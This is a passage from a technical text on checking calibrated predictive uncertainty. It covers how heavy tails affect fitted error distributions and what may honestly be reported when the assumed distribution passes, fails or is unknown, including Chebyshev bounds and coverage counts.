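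Even when D is fitted on a third split, it includes any heavy tails that come from errors in u. In the flat and steep example, the kurtosis of 12.7 roughly doubles the simulated reference for the ENCE at 100 points per bin. A model that should fail may then pass on any number of fresh test points, because the error in u has been fitted as part of the shape. The checks within groups of inputs therefore have to come before the fit.

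### What may be reported

If the prescribed D passes its tests on fresh data, the user may report the model's own intervals at any level the test set could check, and may use statistics with simulated references. The report should give the size of the test set, the range of inputs and the smallest departure the test would probably have detected. Probabilities of very rare errors still depend on the model's assumptions, because a test set of a thousand errors, for example, provides no evidence about an error that happens once in a million predictions. A D fitted on calibration data can pass in the same way, but the user should describe it as fitted and as an average over the test inputs.

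If D fails but the scale is right, u is still a valid standard deviation, averaged over inputs like those tested. The user can still report the ZMS, other statistics that do not depend on D, and the coverage measured at particular levels, but not normal tail probabilities. If the z-scores have mean zero and variance one, at least 95% of them lie within 4.47 of zero, whatever their distribution's shape, by Chebyshev's inequality. If the distribution also has a single peak, the limit falls to 2.98. Both limits are much wider than the normal distribution's 1.96, so a conformal interval is usually more useful, reported with a note that its guarantee is an average over inputs.

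If D is unknown, because nobody kept the predictive samples or the test set is too small to check its shape, the user should report counts and their uncertainty. For example, the user can report that 47 of 50 observations fell inside the stated 95% intervals, with a standard error of about three percentage points, which makes the result weak evidence. The user should also report an interval for the ZMS, which is the main evidence about scale. A statistic that needs a simulated reference is worth reporting only if the verdict is the same under both a normal and a heavy-tailed D, and the user should give both references.
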